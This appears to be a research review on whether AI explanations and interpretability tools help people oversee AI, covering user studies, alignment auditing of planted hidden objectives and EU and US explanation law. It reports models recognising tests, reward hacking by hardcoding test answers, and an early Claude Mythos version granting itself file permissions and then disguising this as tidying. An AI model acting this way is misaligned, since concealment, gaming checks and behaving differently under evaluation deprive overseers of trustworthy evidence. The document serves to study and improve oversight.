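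The type of explanation made no clear difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples of similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the gaps between them could easily be due to chance. Haag suspects that the fit between explanation and task matters more. To use a counterfactual, for instance, people have to think through a hypothetical change, which may help them learn how a system behaves but not sort cases quickly.

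Haag could not test whether the AI system's accuracy or the users' trust changed the effect, because most of the studies did not report the necessary measures. Most also used post-hoc explanations, so the results provide little evidence about interpretable models. Since Haag measured only accuracy, an average effect near zero could come from large effects in opposite directions, as in the invented example.

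### Lay people and doctors judging skin images

One large experiment did examine the AI system's correct advice and its mistakes separately. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Each participant judged 12 images, of which the AI system got ten right and two wrong. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the image, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V.

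The AI system raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change for each display, in percentage points.

| Display | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations came out best overall because the AI system was usually right:

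(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 ≈ 7.7

The overall differences between displays were not statistically significant. But when the AI system was wrong, people lost significantly more accuracy with a written explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.035). Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the system was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a worse system, written explanations would lower average accuracy when the system was right less than about 58% of the time. But people might well become more careful with such a system.

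The written explanations applied vague criteria to unclear evidence more often than they invented features of the image, which they rarely did. In one case the AI system mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited a mismatch between the mole's two halves. Such a mismatch is a real warning sign of melanoma, but a person without medical training has no good way to judge whether it is decisive. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes how doctors may, as a result, have to talk a patient out of a wrong diagnosis as well as find the right one.

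Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin condition in each image without a list of options. Without AI, their first answer was correct only 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 points and the written explanation by 17.7, though the difference was not statistically significant. Wrong advice barely affected the physicians' accuracy. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI system against their training, while lay people use its explanation to form an opinion.

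That is plausible, but this result is weak evidence for it. Wrong advice can't do much to lower the accuracy of doctors who are right about only one image in nine. Xu and colleagues tried to account for the difference in difficulty by giving the same task to 320 medical students, more of whom were "deferential", meaning that they got every image wrong that the AI system got wrong. Someone who ignored the system but couldn't diagnose those images would also count as deferential, so the measure partly reflects skill.

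Written explanations did help the physicians in one way, by making their confidence match their accuracy much better (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). A doctor who knows when a diagnosis is uncertain can order a test or ask a colleague.

### Promising ideas turned down

Experience did not protect the evaluators in another experiment. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with social benefits. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluated 48 entries to a 2024 competition on health equity. Some worked without AI, some saw whether GPT-4 would pass or fail each entry, and some also saw its reasons.

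Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in the latest version of the paper, GPT-4's recommendations without reasons improved evaluators' decisions, as judged against an independent expert panel. Adding reasons made the evaluators follow GPT-4 more often but did not improve their decisions. They became especially likely to follow recommendations to reject an entry, so they turned down more entries that the panel thought should advance. These wrong rejections were cases of overreliance, because the evaluators were following bad advice.

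*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, an earlier account by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports a somewhat more favourable result, with evaluators who had either kind of AI help doing better than those who worked alone. In both versions, adding reasons increased compliance but not quality. The expert panel's choices are opinions about which ideas are promising, so a "mistake" here is less certain than a wrong diagnosis. Wrongly rejecting a good entry is also hard to correct later, because judges in the next round never see it, whereas they can still reject a weak entry that got through.

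### Explanations and unfair decisions

People who oversee an AI system may also be expected to notice discrimination. Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), cited in *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), studied how explanations affect people's sense of fairness and their willingness to override recommendations. They found that explanations based on the inputs did not improve distributive fairness, or how fairly decisions share out benefits and burdens.

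*Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as loan officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000. They could find out why an AI system rated one borrower as riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender had influenced the rating. Many chose not to look, most often when their bonus depended on the borrower repaying the loan. Optional explanations therefore offer applicants little protection if users profit from not looking at them.

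Better predictions can make decisions fairer even without explanations. Xu and colleagues trained their melanoma model to be about equally accurate on light and dark skin. When lay people used it, the gap between their accuracy on light and dark skin fell from 3.2 to 1.7 points. Xu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues, in which an AI system that was right only 47% of the time widened the gap among doctors.

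### How explanations go wrong

Explanations fail partly because people barely read them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI system's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Most groups also saw an explanation, as highlighted data, a bar chart or text. Half of the final choices took less than six seconds.

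In part of the study, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% did not follow the instruction. This probably exaggerates how little people read explanations, because the case was the easiest in the set and the AI system agreed with every participant's first choice. Some may also have read the instruction and ignored it because it was so odd.

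Skimming did not seem to hurt the participants much. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% on their own to 72.3% with the AI system, and those who decided quickly were no less accurate. But the system was right in 11 of 15 cases, or 73.3%, so participants would have done about as well by always following it. They gave their final answer in roughly half the time when the system's answer matched their own. This saves effort when both are right, but it also means that people have no prompt to check the explanation when both are wrong, so they miss the mistake.

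Another possible reason is that people treat the existence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Matschak and colleagues asked 200 people whether used cars were worth more than $15,000, and made the AI system wrong half the time. About half of the participants saw SHAP explanations. Over 12 cars, the average participant switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times, so the advice made their decisions slightly worse.

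People who found the system more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome. Both attitudes went with more harmful switches. In standardised units, Matschak and colleagues estimated the total effect of perceived transparency as

−0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = +0.173

The first number is transparency's direct effect, which reduced harmful switches. The other two are its effects through trust and through shifted responsibility.

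These estimates are much weaker evidence than they look. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but not how transparent people found the system, and someone who already trusts a system may rate it highly on everything. Seeing an explanation raised perceived transparency by only 0.192. Multiplied by 0.173, that implies a tiny effect of about 0.03 on harmful switches. The direct correlation between seeing an explanation and harmful switches was 0.105, too small to be statistically significant among 200 people.

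Many studies rely on subjective ratings, which are a poor substitute for observing people's decisions. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues found that such ratings did not predict how well people performed with an AI system.

The experiment with MIT Solve more directly supports the idea that people rely on explanations instead of checking the AI's output. The paper, as quoted by Wright, concludes that explanations reduced useful overrides of the AI by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". A language model can write persuasive text whether or not that text reflects how the model reached its answer.

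Explanations can also teach people things that are false. Spitzer and colleagues asked 160 people to sort photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. The AI system's advice was always correct, but the researchers gave one group explanations based on features of the wrong style, so a building correctly labeled Art Nouveau might come with a description of another style. Participants then classified more buildings without help and described each style in their own words.

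| Group (40 people each) | Accuracy with support | Accuracy afterwards, without AI | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice with wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

People who read wrong explanations described the architectural styles significantly worse than people who received only the advice. They were also less accurate at classifying buildings afterward than people who read correct explanations, but this difference was not statistically significant, and they still did better than before the experiment. There is therefore stronger evidence that the wrong explanations taught people a false account of the styles than that they made people worse at the task. This could still matter for oversight, because someone who has learned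 the wrong signs of a style may later reject correct advice or accept a mistake.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

Spitzer and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues that did find less overreliance when people were given explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit, and that explanations work only if they make checking easier.

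Suppose a clerk uses an AI system that is wrong about one document in ten, and each mistake takes an hour to fix. Checking every document would save an average of six minutes of corrections per document. If each check takes ten minutes, checking wastes time. If the explanation quotes the sentence the answer depends on, and the clerk can find and read it in two minutes, checking becomes worthwhile. A fluent summary of the system's reasons would not make checking worthwhile if the clerk still had to read the whole document to verify it.

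This may explain why explanations help more on some tasks than on others. Anyone could check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by putting three points into a formula. A reader could tell at once that the word "Posting" is not evidence that someone is an atheist. But a heat map over a mole doesn't show the viewer whether the mole is cancer. A sentence about its irregular border doesn't help either, unless the viewer knows how irregular a harmless mole can be.

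People who know the task also find it easier to check an AI system's work. Spitzer and colleagues describe studies of AI programming assistants in which experts could find and correct errors in the code, while novices often struggled. In an earlier bird classification study by Morrison and colleagues, wrong explanations misled people who knew nothing about the subject. The people who most need an AI system's help are therefore often the least able to use its explanations to catch its mistakes.

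Lane and colleagues (2025) found that evaluators who engaged more closely with GPT-4's objective reasons for failing an entry overrode it more often, especially when they saw a written rationale. Reading the reasons may not have caused the overrides, because evaluators who already disagreed may have read more carefully. Still, the finding suggests that the same text can help people check the AI's decision or take the place of checking, depending on how they use it.

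Explanations may also make people less likely to reject good advice. In the architecture experiment the advice was always right, so participants who received it made mistakes only when they rejected it. Those given advice alone made mistakes on 12.1% of buildings, compared with 7.5% for those also given correct explanations. With 40 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance, but research that looks only at overreliance could easily miss such a benefit.

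### Changing the interface

The best-studied remedy is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the AI system's advice. Spillner and colleagues cite three experiments. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three designs meant to make people think, one of which asked for a first judgement. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less. Green and Chen (2019) found that asking for a first judgement improved joint performance. Fogliato and colleagues found that it made people less likely to agree with the AI system, which is an improvement only if they reject more bad advice than good.

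Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to judge each image before or after seeing the AI system's advice. The two groups' final accuracy was almost the same, among both lay people and physicians. Showing the advice first seemed to increase deference, however. Among physicians with written explanations, the share who missed every image on which the system was wrong was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. Among lay people, the average increase was 8.4 points, which was not significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences. The comparison differs from most real uses of AI because participants who saw the advice first made their final decision after it had disappeared from the screen.

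A first judgement does not make people read explanations. Every participant in the analysis by Spillner and colleagues had made one, and most still missed the hidden instruction. A first judgement also does not help when the person and the AI system independently make the same mistake. It does provide a record of disagreements, which an organisation can use to decide when a case needs a second opinion. Xu and colleagues suggest asking for a second opinion automatically whenever the AI system's advice substantially changes someone's first judgement.

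Another idea is to present evidence against the system's answer as well as for it. Xu and colleagues propose showing doctors similar cases or conflicting features when their first diagnosis differs from the AI system's. Matschak and colleagues suggest using explanations that contrast two possible answers, warning users that an explanation may be imprecise, and requiring users to justify any change of mind. Neither team tested its proposals. Requiring a justification might also discourage helpful switches, which were already rarer than harmful ones in the car experiment.

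Xu and colleagues also suggest showing the public similar images instead of written explanations, because people have to compare the images actively. Their results only partly support this. When the AI system was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 17.0 points with similar images, 21.1 points with written explanations and 14.6 points with the prediction alone.

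## Does looking inside large language models help to check them?

A language model can give a persuasive reason for an answer without having used that reason, so some researchers examine the model's internal activity instead. This research, called mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain a neural network through its internal parts and computations. It matters more for oversight now that models increasingly recognise tests, because good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if a model may behave differently elsewhere. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

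Suppose, using invented figures, that a faulty model misbehaves in half of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests and in none of those it does. If it recognises none, 20 tests will almost certainly expose the fault. If it recognises 96%, its chance of misbehaving in any one test is 2%, and 20 tests will miss the fault about two-thirds of the time (0.98²⁰ = 0.67). A model that suspects it is being tested may not change its behaviour, so the real loss of evidence could be much smaller. But Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report (described in Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*) that the problem weakens behavioural evidence and that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

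### What the tools compute

For each token of text, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called activations. Each number comes from one neuron. Researchers once hoped that each neuron would represent one concept, but many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the theory that replaced this hope, which is that combinations of neurons represent concepts. Neurons 1 and 2 might mean "cat" when active together, 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, so a network could represent far more concepts than it has neurons.

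A linear probe looks for one concept that the researcher has chosen. In Astral Codex Ten's example, a researcher averages the activations of three neurons over many texts about cats and gets w = (0.8, 0, 0.35). The probe scores the activations h of a new text as

score = w · h

Activations of (0.7, 0.5, 0.4) score 0.56 + 0.14 = 0.70, while (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) score about 0.12. Researchers usually learn w from examples with and without the concept. A high score shows that the activations contain information about cats, but the model may not use that information. Someone also has to think of the concept before they can test for it.

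A sparse autoencoder finds its own concepts. It is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, or feature, each a is the strength of that feature, which can't be negative, and b is a constant. If ĥ is the sum on the right, a typical training procedure minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

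The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero. A person or another language model then reads the texts that activate each feature most and names the feature. The name is a guess, and the dictionary can leave out concepts that the model uses.

Circuit tracing estimates how features or neurons affect one another in producing an output. One common estimate multiplies the activity of an earlier unit by the rate at which a later unit changes with it. If the earlier unit's activity is 2 and the later unit's activity rises by 0.3 for each increase of 1, the contribution is 0.6. Repeating this from the output back to the input gives a graph of the most important steps. Because the estimate relies on gradients, it can be inaccurate for large changes, as a saliency map can. Weight-sparse transformers have much smaller circuits, but they need far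 more computation.

Steering changes the activations while the model is running:

h → h + αv

Here v is a direction and α sets the strength of the change. To make a model more honest, for example, a researcher might set v to the difference between its activations on honest and dishonest answers. If the output changes as expected, the direction has some causal effect on the output, which a probe cannot show.

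Some newer tools describe activations in sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from two copies of a language model. One copy learns to turn activations into a short text, and the other learns to reconstruct the activations from that text alone. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The training does not directly reward true statements, so the texts contain false details. For example, a description of activations from a passage about a royal dynasty might name a king whom the passage never mentions. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words.

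They also used steering to check a description. Asked to complete a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 ended the next line with "rabbit". The description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote this description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back to activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. At a high enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, which is good evidence that the model had planned its rhyme. But the steering worked only about half the time.

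### The search for a planted objective

Researchers don't have a full list of the hidden faults in a real model, so they test auditing methods on faults they have planted. In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to find it. The objective was reward hacking, or earning high scores in training in ways the developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes the model as a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An auditor could easily notice the chocolate habit without working out what connected it to the others.

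Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. Four results are too few to tell whether a team's tools or its skill made the difference, and no team could repeat the exercise once it knew the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent that they could run from scratch as often as they liked. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools.

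A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. The success rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings. The interpretability tools and the search of training data were both key to success. In one run, for example, evidence from inside the model suggested that it recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by testing the model. The agent may succeed less often on other models, because the researchers developed it on the same game that they used to test it.

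An outside auditor may not have a model's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents their natural language autoencoder and found that the agents could succeed at auditing without that data. AI Beat (2026) reports success rates of 12% to 15% with the tool and under 3% with other interpretability methods. Tools that look inside a model can therefore partly make up for missing training data, although the agents still failed in most cases.

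### Internal tools against better questions

The AuditBench study covers a much wider range of faults. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They used either conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or documents that described it. They then trained the copies not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as a success.

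With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most helpful additions did not involve the model's internals:

| Added to ordinary chat | Uses internal activity? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A helper model writes openings for the tested model to continue as plain text | No | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up conversations in which the tested model writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
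| A helper model writes the first words of the tested model's answers | No | 51.6% |
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Honesty steering did harm because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted its time on false leads. The usefulness of the five internal tools together depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

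| Training | Average change from adding an internal tool |
|---|---|
| Documents, weaker training against confession | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations, weaker training against confession | +0.9 points |
| Documents, stronger training against confession | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations, stronger training against confession | −3.8 points |

These changes average almost exactly zero. Without honesty steering, the average success rate of the internal tools would rise to about 39%, still far below 58.0%. On the hardest group of models, in the last row, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

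Internal tools did help to find particular behaviours. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. In one version, the investigator found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Two of the methods that used a helper model found it in 15 runs. Another behaviour was giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. None of the internal tools helped to find it, but having the model write the user's messages exposed it in 15 of 16 runs, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

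Investigators also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and didn't form the right hypothesis. A more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might do better.

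Simple methods have failed too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier auditing game in which people with only outside access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Another method changes the model's weights instead of reading its activations. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) found that a little extra training on a small, fixed set of examples can reveal hidden behaviours, even if the auditor does not know what triggers them. But the paper does not compare this method with others used for auditing.

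### Faults that nobody planted

Planted faults may be unusually easy to see from the inside. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested internal tools on odd behaviour that models had picked up by themselves. They first established causes by editing prompts. The model Gemma 3 27B, for instance, had to explain a program containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

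Since "random" is at least 0 and less than 1, randomNum(10, 2) gives whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the inputs a and b, it misstated it in only one of 30. The original names had apparently led it to treat 10 as a maximum.

Claude Opus 4.8 then saw the original conversations and predicted whether particular edits would change the behaviour. An edit counted as having an effect if the behaviour's frequency changed by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it changed by 15 points or less. Access to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder did not improve Opus's predictions. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

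The tools' output almost always mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely a connection between them. The output of natural language autoencoders included a statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. A planted fault is easier to spot because it often appears as an out-of-place concept, such as a secret word that is not in the prompt. A natural fault may come from something already in the prompt, like the names "max" and "min".

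The test did not cover every use of internal tools. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering because it comes close to running the experiment that Opus had to predict, and they did not test circuit tracing. Anyone who can edit the prompt doesn't need these predictions, so internal tools would be most valuable for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test. Poor results on questions with known answers are a reason to distrust the tools on questions without them, but they don't prove that the tools fail there.

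### Internal evidence in safety assessments

Anthropic has nevertheless used internal evidence when deciding how far to trust its own models. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, it investigated why early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions of the activations showed the model repeatedly representing the user's first language as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, which confirmed the cause. Someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues are less impressed, because Claude Opus could guess this cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

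In the same audit, Anthropic's researchers found signs that the model treated some situations as tests without mentioning it. Nobody can check this directly, so the researchers checked whether the signs appeared where they would expect them. The signs appeared in 16% of tests that offered a chance to do something destructive and 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench, but in under 1% of real conversations. They also became less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic. This pattern is decent evidence that the tool measures something real, though not that each reading is correct.

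Internal evidence changed how Anthropic understood an incident with Claude Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, from the news site Transformer, reports that an early version inserted code that gave it permission to edit a file it should not have been able to change. It then removed the code and described this as harmless tidying. Features for "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active at the time, and a description of the activations read "cleanup to avoid detection", so the comment looked like a cover-up instead of an innocent mistake. Anthropic was still fairly confident that the model was trying to complete the user's task by unacceptable means and had no unrelated hidden goal. It called the model its best aligned so far, but also probably its greatest alignment risk, mainly because it was so capable.

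Anthropic tried to measure systematically whether Claude Mythos 5.2 recognised that it was being tested. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the transcripts of the model's behavioural audit, and another model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that the internal evidence linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

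Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether the behaviour got better or worse. Readers therefore can't tell how far to discount the audit's results. The scores also depend on linking an internal state to a choice, which the tools in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment rarely did. The internal evidence gave a reason for doubt, but Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment as low, and Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

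### The dispute over single neurons

By 2025 many researchers had lost confidence in sparse autoencoders. Astral Codex Ten recounts that different teams produced different maps of the same model, and that an apparent "God" feature might respond to any vaguely religious text or to something unrelated. In practical work such as lie detection, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods. Google DeepMind also published negative results that year and turned its interpretability research towards practical tasks. Anthropic kept working on the method, and its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a version that averages over a whole conversation turn.

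In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. He thinks a famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1, which responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, detects pointed, V-shaped outlines. Researchers had taken its responses as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Hindustan Times reports in *AI models may not be so opaque after all* that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

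Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to neurons growing related branches. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's estimates for the open model Qwen3-32B. These estimates treat a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

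In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Mowshowitz points out that this figure is not directly comparable with the later 90%, because the two come from different models and only the later one counts poles. Cammarata's new estimate for GPT-2 XL allows a fairer comparison. In a random sample of 500 of its neurons, about 70% had one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so the increase is too large to be chance. It could still reflect a looser standard, since an imaginative reader can find a common theme in almost any list.

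According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds Cammarata's work interesting but thinks it uses too loose a definition of a neuron with a single meaning. He also thinks several of the examples still look like mixtures of meanings. Cammarata calls the language model figures preliminary and has promised a technical paper.

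In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity about as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do, and they used neurons to build a method for tracing circuits. If this result holds up, auditors could trace circuits through the model's neurons without first training a sparse autoencoder, which might leave something out.

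Understanding individual neurons would not be enough to make a model easy to check. Nanda worries that people may understand some of what each neuron does but have no guarantee that their picture is complete. In Nanda's example, a harmless neuron for pointed objects might form part of a dangerous plan when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Even GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by current standards, has about 47 billion pairs of neurons.

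## What explanations does the law require, and can people use them?

People who are refused a loan cannot examine how the lender's model works internally or send it test queries, so they depend on what the law requires the lender to tell them. European Union law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, and United States law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Either can give applicants enough information to correct wrong data, but little information about whether the model itself is fair.

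### European data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people obtain their personal data and "meaningful information about the logic involved".

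A bank might use the word "solely" to avoid these duties by buying a score from another company and having an employee sign the refusal. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) limited this option in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a credit score counts as an automated decision in itself if the buyer "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. But the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit.

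An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that CK should receive her data, the formula, the value she was given for each factor and the ranges of data that would get the same value. The expert thought the company would also have to list other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU held that the company must explain to CK the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, concisely and intelligibly, however complex the calculation. A formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not follow it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The company also had to explain why the result it had disclosed differed from the one that led to the refusal.

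The phrase "actually applied" comes close to legally requiring that explanations be faithful, but the applicant has little means of enforcing this. The Vienna court had worried that a company could give a false explanation. Under the judgment, a company that claims a trade secret must show the protected information to a data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever access would reveal a trade secret. An official who sees the formula could compare it with the explanation, even if the applicant never sees the formula.

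Enforcing the right to an explanation can take years. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and the CJEU gave its answer in February 2025. Few people would pursue a refused phone contract for that long, though later applicants can rely on the judgment.

### The AI Act after its 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. These include the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring, and AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of these duties but did not reword the three articles most relevant to explanations.

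| Article | Duty | Start date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider, which develops or sells the system, must make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and supply instructions | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| 14 | The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, including by overriding or stopping it | The same dates |
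| 86 | The organisation using an Annex III system must explain to an affected person the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not postponed, so apparently 2 August 2026 |

Under Article 13, the information goes to the bank, so the article does not help an applicant directly. The European Commission can limit Articles 13 and 14 for some products covered by Annex I where other product laws protect people at least as well. It has until August 2027 to specify which products and duties this affects.

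It is unclear whether Article 86 has any effect before December 2027, despite its earlier start date. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right belongs to a chapter on monitoring and remedies, which the amendment did not postpone. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that Article 86 covers nothing until then. An applicant could reply that legislators would have postponed it explicitly if they had wanted to.

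Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in service before the new start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that keeps its existing scoring model may therefore be exempt from Article 86 even after December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so it matters most when an employee makes the decision with an AI system's help and the GDPR right does not apply. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, asks for guidelines to ensure that explanations let people recognise breaches of the Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight, and complain to a regulator. BEUC also wants companies to explain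 significant decisions without waiting for a request. These demands go well beyond the wording of Article 86, which mentions only the system's role and the decision's main elements.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a model makes the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender generally has 30 days to notify the applicant. The notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or a failing score.

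The official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors the lender actually used, but the lender need not explain how or why they counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence", for example, without adding that the applicant moved too recently.

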